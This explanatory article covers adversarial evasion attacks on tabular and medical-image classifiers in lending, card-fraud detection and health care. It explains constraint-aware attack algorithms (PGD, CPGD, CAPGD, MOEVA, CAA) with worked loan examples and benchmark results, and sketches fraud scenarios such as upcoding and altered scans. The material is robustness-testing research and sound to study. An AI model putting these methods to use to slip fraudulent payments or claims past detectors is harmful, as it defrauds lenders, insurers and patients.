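# Adversarial robustness of deep classifiers in health care and finance

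## What is an adversarial input, and what are domain constraints?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters, card payments into genuine and fraudulent, or scans into healthy and diseased. A deep classifier is a neural network that passes its input through several layers of simple arithmetic. Training on past cases sets the coefficients of that arithmetic, called its parameters.

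An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, such inputs were first demonstrated against spam filters in 2004, and the method that made them easy to find for neural networks dates to 2013. NIST uses the term evasion for altering an input at the moment of decision. Poisoning is a separate problem and means corrupting the data that a model learns from.

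Pictures have had most of the attention. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and mid-2024. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, found 53 that introduce or apply attacks on models of tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, the usual form of bank and hospital records. (The two counts use different criteria, but the gap is wide.)

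A domain constraint is a rule that every real record in a field obeys. For example, a borrower's open credit accounts cannot outnumber the borrower's total accounts. Tabular data obeys rules like this that photographs don't. These constraints might protect a classifier, because they exclude most alterations, or they might only defeat attacks whose designers ignored them.

### Loss, gradient and the standard definition

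A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, x, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels or the amount, income and term on a loan application. It computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. When there are only two classes, the operator usually sets a threshold instead. For example, a bank might reject every application whose risk score exceeds the threshold.

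The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the model's output is for an input x, where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct class. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in θ or x increases. Training uses the gradient for θ to change the parameters so that the loss falls, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient for x to change the input so that the loss rises.

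In the standard definition, an adversarial example is an input x + δ such that

size of δ ≤ ε, and the classifier's answer on x + δ is not y.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. Researchers mostly measure the size of a change by its L2 or L-infinity distance. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. If an attacker shifts each of 100 numbers by 0.03, the L-infinity distance is 0.03 and the L2 distance is 0.3. Some papers, such as *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), instead look for the smallest δ that changes the classifier's prediction.

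The usual way to find such a δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input, and move every number by a small fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss.
2. If the result lies further than ε from the original, bring it back to the nearest point within the budget. For L-infinity this means clipping each number to within ε of its starting value.
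3. Repeat from the new point for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection in step 2:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst δ, but there is some reason to trust it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images, and almost every run ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, still describe PGD as the basis of the best current attacks. However, the restart experiment used only images, where any small change to the input produces another image.

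### Why the definition fits records badly

Every pixel in an image is a number on the same scale, from 0 to 255, and slight changes to many pixels do not change what a person sees. A small distance between the original and altered images is therefore a proxy for whether the altered image keeps its meaning and is still a valid image. In a medical or financial record, even a tiny change can alter the meaning or make the record invalid.

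Field types cause the most obvious failures. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe a detector of fraudulent web pages with a yes-or-no field for whether the page uses a certain mail function. A gradient attack may set that field to 0.5, a value no real page can have. Categorical fields fail in the same way. Programmers usually store a category with K options as K numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0 (one-hot encoding). Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FraudBench*, a set of standard tests for fraud and credit models, that a continuous attack can produce a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

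Income is in dollars, an interest rate in per cent and age in years, so a raw distance across the three has no sensible meaning. Researchers therefore rescale the fields, often to run from 0 to 1, and the choice of scale determines which changes count as small. Under one-hot encoding, switching from one category to another changes two numbers by 1 each, an L2 distance of about 1.41. An L2 budget of 0.5 rules out every such switch, even one an applicant could make by ticking a different box.

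Several groups have replaced the distance used in the standard definition. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) combine straight-line distance for numeric fields with a count of changed positions for categorical ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues limit the attacker's cost instead of the distance.

A small change to an input can also change the correct answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing "employed" to "unemployed", which alters only one field. A lender that rejects the altered application has probably made the correct decision, but the standard definition would count the rejection as a successful attack.

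Some distance limit may still be justified. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* that bank staff check some decisions by hand, so large alterations risk discovery. They chose L2 as the most established measure, and noted that nobody had yet tested the alternatives against human judgement.

Constraints that link fields are the hardest for PGD to satisfy. PGD changes each field separately, but an equation linking several fields holds for only a tiny fraction of possible records, so a step that ignores the equation almost always breaks it. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, ran plain PGD on a neural network trained on the Lending Club loan data (LCLD), a public credit-scoring dataset. PGD changed the model's answer on 22.2% of the rejected applications, but none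 of the altered records satisfied the dataset's constraints. Five years later, Zeng and colleagues found much the same with a newer attack run without the constraints. Only about one in a thousand of the altered records that changed the model's answer was valid.

### The rule set

The repair is to write the rules into the definition. Call the list of rules Ω. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* a change δ is allowed only if

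size of δ ≤ ε, and x + δ satisfies every rule in Ω.

An adversarial example that meets both conditions is a valid adversarial example; many papers write "feasible" or "realistic". The rules come in four kinds:

- Immutability covers fields that the attacker cannot change, such as a date of birth, a blood group or an entry in a credit bureau's files. The fields left over are the mutable features.
- Bounds give a field its lowest and highest value: an age between 0 and 120, a payment above zero.
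- Type restricts a field to whole numbers, to continuous values or to a fixed set of categories.
- Relations tie fields to one another. Total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt, and open accounts cannot exceed total accounts.

The 2021 framework includes a small formal language that expresses all four. It has arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or", and it can refer to a field's original value, so immutability can be written as an equation (new value = old value).

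Immutability is a slightly different kind of constraint from the others in this list. It describes what the attacker can change, while bounds, types and relations describe the data. A record with a different date of birth is still valid, but it describes a different person. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure the two kinds of constraint separately.

The lists of constraints can be long. For LCLD, the 2021 framework had 94 bounds, 19 immutable fields and 10 relations, 7 of them non-linear. In *TabularBench*, a later collection of test cases, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) count 31 linear relations over the 186 fields of WiDS, a public dataset of intensive-care patients. These rules have to be written by hand or extracted from data. Validity in this technical sense is relative to the stated rules, Ω, so a valid record can still look wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention a reported income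 that no longer fits the applicant's declared expenses.

The 2021 framework treats the set of constraints Ω as empty for images and therefore leaves them out. This is roughly right for ordinary photographs, apart from the limits on pixel values, but medical images and signals have a different kind of constraint.

### One loan, worked through

The best-known relation in LCLD links the monthly instalment to the loan amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the term of t months:

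instalment = A · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

Take 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months. Then (1.01)³⁶ is about 1.4308, and the instalment comes to 332.14 dollars.

Suppose an attack finds that the model would approve the application if the amount were 9,800 dollars. The instalment must then change to 325.50 dollars. If the altered record still holds 332.14, one line of code that recomputes the instalment will find the gap of 6.64 dollars, and the bank can set the record aside before the classifier scores it. *TabularBench* assumes a similar check, in which a monitoring system quarantines any input that violates a constraint.

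The amount is easier to exploit than the term, because the instalment is proportional to the amount and both fall by 2%. Stretching the same 10,000 dollars over 60 months cuts the instalment by a third, to 222.44 dollars. An attacker who changes the term must also make this large change to the instalment, which uses up part of the budget. The instalment is also an input to the model, so the forced change may push the risk score in the wrong direction.

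### The vector and the thing behind it

A borrower fills in a form, and the bank's software computes the model's input, a list of numbers, from it. The borrower cannot enter those numbers directly. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) studies malicious Android apps, but its terms also apply to health care and finance. Real objects (apps, loan applications, patients) make up the problem space. The lists of numbers make up the feature space, and a feature mapping converts each object into a list.

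Nobody can generally invert the mapping from real objects to features, so an attacker may compute a list of numbers that the classifier would accept but no real object produces. Changing one feature of a real object also changes others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, a borrower who asks for 200 dollars less also changes the instalment and any debt-to-income ratio the bank calculates, perhaps without knowing that the bank calculates one.

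An applicant cannot violate the instalment formula, because the bank's software fills in that field. Only someone who edits the numbers directly can violate it, as researchers do when they test models. For them, Ω substitutes for the mapping by ruling out lists of numbers that no application could have produced.

An attack can change the real object rather than the feature values that represent it. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for such an attack: the attacker must be able to make the change, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a person, and the change must survive any data cleaning before classification. Changing real objects requires different tools in each field, so most experiments on financial and medical records work in feature space, where they change the feature values directly.

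### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. Few loan applicants have this access, but testers assume it because they want to know the worst case.

In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, either the scores or just the final decision, and searches by trial and error. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which an attacker could easily send to an automated payment service but not to a mortgage desk. Where queries are limited, the attacker can use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, attacking it with full knowledge of how it works, and submitting the results to the real target in the hope that both models make the same mistakes. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, for instance knowing which fields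 it uses but not its parameters.

Knowledge of the defence matters as well. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that somebody constructs after the defence is completely specified, making use of that knowledge. The demand is easy to state and hard to meet. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose own designers had attempted adaptive tests. NIST's 2025 account still describes a field in which researchers test defences against weak attackers and stronger attacks later break them. (In the name *Constrained Adaptive Attack* the word has a different sense: the attack adjusts its own step size as it runs.)

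### Keeping score

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* counts an input as correctly classified if the attack produces an invalid record. This is fair, since the bank could reject such a record, but a weak attack can then produce as high a score as a robust model. Any published robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. The attack success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only when the attack starts from inputs that the model had classified correctly, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out.

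Fraud detection needs a measure other than accuracy because fraud is rare. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority counted about 17.06 million fraudulent payments in 2024 among 111.05 billion made with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or 0.015%. A program that approves every payment would be more than 99.98% accurate but catch no fraud.

The failure is visible in precision, the share of alarms that are real fraud, and recall, the share of real fraud that raises an alarm. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives a toy example with 20 inputs. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, a classifier's accuracy and precision are both 0.6. With 5 positives and 15 negatives and the same error rates, accuracy stays at 0.6 but precision drops to 0.33.

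Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1 and a random one scores the share of positives in the data, so the same score can reflect very different performance on different datasets. In *FraudBench*, a neural network scored 0.308 before any attack on LCLD, where 20% of loans are positives, and 0.683 on a card-fraud dataset where 0.17% of payments are. Those scores are about 1.5 times and 400 times what a random classifier would get.

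### Training against the attack

The most direct defence is to train the model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote this adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over the training data, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each training input that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered inputs with their correct labels. In practice, the program runs a few rounds of PGD on each batch of data, adjusts the parameters, and moves to the next batch. If the loss were small for every allowed δ, no allowed attack could succeed. But PGD only estimates the inner maximum, so the trained model comes without a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget can alter its answer on a given input. A change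 to a photograph is allowed if it is within ε, but a change to a loan or patient record must also be consistent with Ω. Training that ignores Ω is partly wasted on records that could never occur.

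## Who would manipulate these classifiers, and what can they change?

The features an attacker can change and the size of the attack budget both depend on who the attacker is. A borrower and a hospital technician have access to different data, and the technician may get far more tries.

### Borrowers

A borrower who manipulates a loan application wants a loan that the bank would otherwise refuse, or a lower rate. The borrower can change fields on the form, such as the amount, the term, the stated income and the job title, but not the credit bureau's file, at least on the day of the application. In an experiment, the researcher decides which fields an attacker can change. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) used the records of about 300,000 home-loan applicants and assumed that an attacker could alter 28 of the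 33 fields, including the time of the loan appointment. For simplicity, they also treated the alterable fields as independent of one another.

A mortgage applicant probably gets only a few attempts to manipulate a bank's classifier, because each one is an application in their own name. A bank that discovers an invented income can refuse the loan and may report a crime. But applicants can legally ask for less money or a longer term, as honest borrowers do.

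### Card fraudsters

Someone with a stolen card wants a payment to go through, preferably a large one. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which proposes an attack that learns by trial and error, assumes that the fraudster can set the amount but cannot modify the fixed features of the card. Kireev and colleagues allowed changes to three fields in a set of about 600,000 transactions: the type of card, the email domain and the type of device. (The type of card is fixed for one card, but a fraudster with several can choose between them.)

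In most published attacks, the attacker queries the model many times and then submits one finished input. The search algorithms of Kireev and colleagues, for example, need thousands of model evaluations. A card fraudster can't practice this way because every query is a real payment attempt. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that each attempt requires a stolen or cloned card, that feedback comes late, and that the detector treats each card according to its own history, so a payment that succeeds on one card may fail on another.

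A transfer attack avoids most of those queries. *FRAUDability* (2023) assumes an attacker who has data similar to the bank's and knows which features and what kind of algorithm the bank uses. This may not be enough, because banks also compute features from a card's past payments, and a fraudster who knows the formula still needs the payment history to work out the values.

A fraudster whose payment is refused may lose the card, but little else unless the police trace the purchase. The fraudster also has no reason to keep the altered payment close to an original one. Kireev and colleagues ask why a defender should worry about a change from 200 to 201 dollars and ignore one from 200 to 2,000.

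### Clinics

A clinic can raise its income by upcoding, or billing for a related but more expensive service than the one it performed. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, call upcoding rampant in the United States and describe medical fraud as a 250-billion-dollar industry. The clinic chooses the billing codes, writes the notes, records how long the anaesthesia lasted and takes the photographs. It also submits claims all year and learns which ones the insurer pays, so it gets far more feedback than a borrower does.

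Doctors who perform unnecessary procedures can face severe penalties. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 of them.

### Insurers and trial sponsors

Insurers and drug companies may hold the images. If they also have a copy of the model, they can try as many alterations as they like in private. The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical rule that requires an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a model finds diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The insurer could add faint noise to mildly positive images so that the model finds fewer cases.

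The sponsor of a cancer trial could do the same to scans taken after treatment, so that a model measures smaller tumours. A lot of money is at stake, since one estimate the paper cites puts the median revenue of a cancer drug at 1.67 billion dollars four years after approval. The sponsor could lose that approval if the alteration were detected. Both scenarios assume that regulators will treat a model's reading as decisive. If the scanner stored a hash of each image (a short code computed from the file, which changes if any pixel does), an investigator could detect either alteration.

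### Insiders with access to scans

A technician, or an intruder on the hospital's network, could alter any pixel of a stored scan. How many alterations they could test depends on whether they can also run the model. An ophthalmologist could make every image look diseased to the model by putting a specially designed patch on the camera lens. A hash taken after capture would not reveal this, because the file itself is never changed.

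The insider's motive is less clear than the clinic's. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Samuel Finlayson dismissed the idea of a doctor sabotaging cancer diagnoses, saying, "There's way more effective ways to kill a person". Money is a more plausible motive, so the insider is most likely an accomplice in one of the billing schemes.

### How many tries outsiders get

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work on AI in industry what access outsiders had to their systems. Only 4.1% described enough access for a white-box attack, and 34.6% described enough for a black-box one. The survey also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published black-box attacks needed:

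| Queries open to outsiders | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

An attack that needs several hundred queries would therefore be possible against at most about 29% of these systems. Most of those have no query limit, but their owners could easily add one. These figures give reason to doubt that attacks needing many queries are practical, but they are not a reliable estimate for banks, because only 4.8% of the respondents (about 13 people) worked in finance or insurance, compared with 15.5% in health care.

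### The argument that health care is exposed

Finlayson and colleagues argue that US health care offers both motive and opportunity to manipulate classifiers. The motive comes from billing, where providers want the highest payment and insurers want the lowest. Claims decisions determine where trillions of dollars go each year, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to check the claims. Many providers already shape their records to get claims approved, so some might adopt a more effective method if one were available.

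The 2018 paper gives most of the technical reasons. Clinics take medical images from standard positions at standard exposures, so an alteration doesn't have to work in different light and from different angles, as it would on a road sign. Nearly all the successful published models at the time started from one of a few networks already trained on ordinary photographs, which makes it easier for an attacker to build a substitute that makes the same mistakes as the target. Specialists also disagree about borderline images, so an auditor would find no clear error if a cheat altered only those.

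Finlayson and colleagues' 2019 article also describes how ordinary fraud might develop into adversarial attacks. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a model classifies the photograph as melanoma. A dishonest clinic would at first submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma. The insurer might then check that the photograph belongs to the right patient, which is feasible because skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The clinic would then have a reason to add adversarial noise to its own patient's photograph, changing the model's answer while leaving the patient identifiable.

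This is plausible, but the clinic has no need for adversarial noise if the insurer doesn't require a model's reading or doesn't check whose mole is in the image. Finlayson and colleagues themselves wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care.

### What researchers have documented since

Surveys of real incidents have found little that resembles these scenarios. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Why do so?*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only three described evasion. One described job seekers who spammed a system to improve their search strategy. The other two described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. None of the three cases came from finance or health care.

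Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, compiled 32 AI security incidents of all kinds from earlier and newly collected reports. Many resulted from lapses in ordinary security practice. Published reports left out so much about the company and the application that the attackers' motives were hard to establish. *Position* (2024), a paper on how to report such incidents, includes real attacks on deployed systems, such as bypassed malware detectors and perception failures in autonomous vehicles, but these examples do not involve banks or hospitals.

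The medical literature still treated the threat as hypothetical four years after the *Science* article. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the insurer and lens-patch scenarios as hypothetical examples. Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning*, altered scans of patients without COVID-19 so that a model misread them, and describe insurance fraud as something dishonest people could attempt. For finance, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, sort attacks into seventeen types. They selected studies that propose or analyse attacks and defences, so their survey is evidence of what researchers can do but doesn't measure how often criminals do it.

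Public evidence of adversarial attacks on lenders, payment systems, insurers or medical imaging is thin, but that doesn't show that such attacks are rare. A fraudulent payment that gets past a detector is recorded as ordinary fraud, with no information about how the fraudster chose the amount. Banks also have little reason to publish the details. But simpler fraud may work well enough, and it is what researchers have documented, including upcoding and exaggerated anaesthesia times. Finlayson told Axios that such billing practices could count as "proto-adversarial attacks".

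### Evasion and forgery

Manipulation can involve evasion or forgery. In evasion, the model makes a mistake that a better model would avoid when given the same record. In forgery, the record itself is false, so even a perfect model that trusted it would make the wrong decision. Upcoding is mostly forgery, and so is inventing a salary. The remedy for an invented salary is to ask for a payslip, since retraining the model wouldn't help.

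Some experiments described as adversarial attacks are closer to forgery. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used a neural network to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from diseased ones. The diagnostic model changed its answer on 69.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly. But it was classifying the altered images quite accurately. When the researchers scored its answers against what those images now showed, it did better than on the real ones (0.94 against 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Five radiologists asked to spot the fakes caught between 29% and 71% of them.

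A cheat can also combine the two methods by using a copy of the model to find which lie would raise the score most. Experiments on financial records rarely separate them, because a higher income looks the same in the data whether the borrower got a raise or made it up. Domain constraints don't separate them either, since an invented income that agrees with every other field satisfies all the rules.

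### Must the truth stay the same?

Research on images usually requires an adversarial example to keep its true class, so an altered photograph of a cat must still show a cat. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement for tabular data. They argue that an altered record is a threat if it is feasible, fits the attacker's budget and achieves the attacker's goal, whatever else has changed. One objection is that a borrower who pays off a debt gets a better score but is also more likely to repay the next loan, so the bank that approves the application hasn't been fooled.

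Kireev and colleagues are right about card fraud. A payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever amount, device or email domain the fraudster uses. Any feasible change that gets the payment through therefore causes a loss, and the defender can count it as a failure of the model.

In lending, the correct answer depends on whether the borrower will repay, which the borrower can change. Suppose a bank rejects anyone whose risk of default is above 20%, and an applicant's risk is 24%. Paying off a credit card might lower both the real risk and the model's estimate to 17%. Moving the balance to a relative's card for a month might lower the estimate to 17% but leave the real risk at 24%. Only the second borrower has gamed the score, but the bank may receive identical records from both.

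To separate manipulation from real improvement, a tester would need to know which changes make people more likely to repay, and a table of past loans doesn't show this directly. Some fields are easy to judge. Booking a different appointment time doesn't make anyone a safer borrower, so a model that responds to that change has a real weakness. A change in loan size is harder to judge because a smaller loan may be easier to repay. Attack success rates on credit data can therefore include correct approvals, which makes them overstate the harm to the lender by an unknown amount.

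The dispute matters less for stored patient records and scans. Editing a blood-pressure reading or adding noise to an X-ray doesn't change the patient's condition, so the correct diagnosis stays the same.

Insurance claims are harder to judge, because the insurer's original decision may be wrong. Finlayson and colleagues report that the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing for the component diseases, such as hypertension, instead. Every code on such a claim is true, and the doctor has only left one out. In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, a reply to the *Science* article, Slee (2019) argued that adversarial examples of this sort resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that the article's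 recommendations might do more harm than good. Kireev and colleagues also accept that people harmed by a classifier may use adversarial examples to seek redress. Whether omitting the code counts as an attack depends on whether the insurer should have paid, and a robustness test cannot determine that.

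## How do testers find inputs that fool a model and still obey the rules?

After deciding which fields an attacker can change and which rules a record must obey, a tester searches within the budget for any record that satisfies every rule and changes the model's answer. Checking every possible record isn't feasible, since 20 fields with ten values each give 10²⁰ combinations. PGD avoids this by following the gradient of the loss, but a rule is either satisfied or broken, so it has no gradient to follow.

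### Turning rules into penalties

To find inputs that obey the rules, Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 framework turns each rule into a penalty, a number that is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows as the record gets further from obeying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | the larger of 0 and a − b |
| a < b | the larger of 0 and a − b + τ, where τ is a tiny positive number |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
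| a must be one of several permitted values | the distance from a to the nearest permitted value |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | the sum of their penalties |
| rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of their penalties |

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. If an altered record lists 12 open accounts out of a total of 10, the penalty is 12 − 10 = 2. With 9 open accounts, the difference is −1, so the penalty is 0.

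For an equality, take again the loan that an attack cut to 9,800 dollars without changing the instalment. The record holds 332.14 dollars where the formula requires 325.50, so the penalty is 6.64. (Real instalments are rounded to the cent, so a tester has to allow a small tolerance here instead of insisting on exactly zero.)

These penalties have gradients. If a record lists 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total, removing one open account or adding one to the total lowers the penalty by 1. Once the record obeys the rule, the penalty is flat and no longer affects the search.

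Adding penalties together is a problem when their units differ, because a gap of 6.64 dollars would count for more than two impossible accounts. Rescaling every field to run from 0 to 1 helps, but the choice of scale still affects how much each rule counts in the search.

### CPGD and why it mostly failed

Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) subtracts the penalties from the loss and then runs PGD on the result:

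L′(x) = L(θ, x, y) − sum of penalty(x, ω) over all rules ω in Ω

A step is worth taking only if it raises the loss by more than it raises the penalties. Suppose a rejected application starts with a loss of 0.3 and no violations, so L′ is 0.3. A change that raises the loss to 0.9 and the penalty to 0.7 lowers L′ to 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the search rejects it. If the penalty is only 0.1, L′ rises to 0.8 and the search accepts the change. But the record is still invalid, and nothing in the formula forces the penalty to zero.

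In the 2021 results on Lending Club loans, CPGD found rule-abiding records for 61.7% of the rejected applications and records that changed the model's answer for 22.0%, but records that did both for only 9.85%. On CTU-13, a dataset of network traffic with 360 relations between fields, it found no valid records. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the number of rules, because each rule adds its own gradient and many of these gradients point in different or opposite directions. Increasing the number of rounds from 500 to 2,000 raised the success rate on loans only from 8.9% to 10.8%.

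They had also tried running plain PGD first and then using a mathematical solver to look for a valid record close to the result. On the traffic data, the solver made every record valid, but the model classified all of them correctly. On the loan data, it usually found no valid record within the limit on how much a record could change.

In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues listed four suspected faults in CPGD. Its steps shrink on a fixed schedule, and it doesn't react when progress stalls. It can get stuck in a region of invalid records. It also starts only from the original record, whereas gradient attacks often do better from a random start.

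### CAPGD

Their replacement, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), addresses each of these. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, and each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of L′, take a step in that direction, and bring the result back within ε of the original.
2. Blend this move with the last one, giving the new move a weight of 0.75 and the previous move 0.25. This momentum helps the search to keep going through small dips.
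3. Apply the budget again, then repair the record by recomputing any field that an equation determines from the others.
4. Store the record if its L′ is the highest so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step.

The step starts at 2ε, twice the budget, so the search begins with large changes and refines them later. CAPGD halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised L′. It also halves the step if neither the best value of L′ nor the step size has changed since then. In a ten-round attack, the first checkpoint comes after three moves, so the step keeps its size only if all three raised L′. With ε = 0.5, repeated halving would take the step from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25.

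The repair handles only equations with a single field on one side, such as the instalment formula, because repairing one field to suit another could otherwise become circular. It also rounds whole-number fields towards their original values, so that rounding can't push them past a bound. The penalty still handles inequalities, such as the one between open and total accounts.

To see which changes mattered, Simonetto and colleagues removed them one at a time. On a dataset of web addresses used for phishing detection, a model's robust accuracy was 10.9% under the full attack and 34.6% without the adaptive step. Removing the repair made no real difference on that dataset, but on the loan data it raised one model's robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%, probably because the loan rules include equations that a gradient step almost always breaks.

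The repair comes after the budget step, so it can push a record back outside the budget. Suppose loan amounts run from 0 to 40,000 dollars and instalments from 0 to 1,500, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attack lowers a loan from 10,000 to 8,000 dollars, a change of 0.05, which uses up the budget if ε is 0.05. The repair then lowers the instalment from 332.14 to 265.71 dollars, a further change of 0.044, and the L2 distance rises to √(0.05² + 0.044²), or about 0.067.

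Reversing the order would not solve this, because applying the budget last can break an equation that the repair has just restored. The 2021 version of CPGD worked in that order. The safe course is to check the finished record against both the rules and the budget. A tester who skips the budget check will count some attacks that exceeded the budget.

### MOEVA

The multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack (MOEVA), also from the 2021 framework, uses no gradients. It keeps a population of altered records and tries to make three numbers small for each:

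- the probability that the model gives to the original class, for instance "will default" for a rejected applicant;
- the distance from the original record;
- the sum of the penalties.

The population starts as identical copies of the original record, which worked better than random records because the original already obeys the rules. In each generation, the program picks pairs of parents and builds children that take some features from one parent and the rest from the other. It then makes small random changes to the children's mutable features, keeping each within its bounds, and selects which records survive.

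Selection relies on dominance. One record dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. For example, record A might have a probability of 0.45, a distance of 0.3 and no penalty, while record B has a probability of 0.40, the same distance and a penalty of 0.2. Neither dominates the other, so both can survive, and a child of the two might combine B's lower probability with A's validity. CPGD has to combine the loss and the penalties in a single sum, and its failures tended to come from trading one against the other.

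MOEVA succeeded on 97.5% of the rejected loan applications and on all of the botnet records in the traffic data. It also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient to follow. However, a typical run has 100 generations of 100 children, which takes about 10,000 model evaluations per record. A bank can run that many on its own model, but it is far more than a card fraudster could try. The traffic data needed even longer runs, with success on 12.9% of records after 100 generations and 99.5% after 500.

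### CAA and the comparison of 2024

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) combines CAPGD, which is fast, with MOEVA, which succeeds on more records. It sets aside the records that the model already gets wrong, runs CAPGD on the rest, and then runs MOEVA only where CAPGD failed. After each attack, it accepts a record only if it obeys every rule, lies within ε of the original and fools the model.

Simonetto and colleagues compared the attacks on four datasets and five kinds of neural network, with ε = 0.5. The phishing dataset has 11,430 web addresses, half of them fraudulent, with 63 features and 14 relations. These are the results for TabTransformer, a network that uses attention (the mechanism behind language models) to process categorical fields:

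| Attack | Accuracy left | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | – |
| CPGD | 91.9% | – |
| CAPGD | 10.9% | 1 second |
| MOEVA | 18.2% | 75 seconds |
| CAA | 8.9% | 17 seconds |

CAA was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network. The exception was one network on the loan data, where an older search attack called BF* reduced accuracy to 53.0% and CAA reduced it to 53.6%. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA. This speedup depends on CAPGD finding the easy cases. On the traffic data, CAPGD found no inputs that fooled any of the five networks, so CAA took slightly longer than MOEVA alone.

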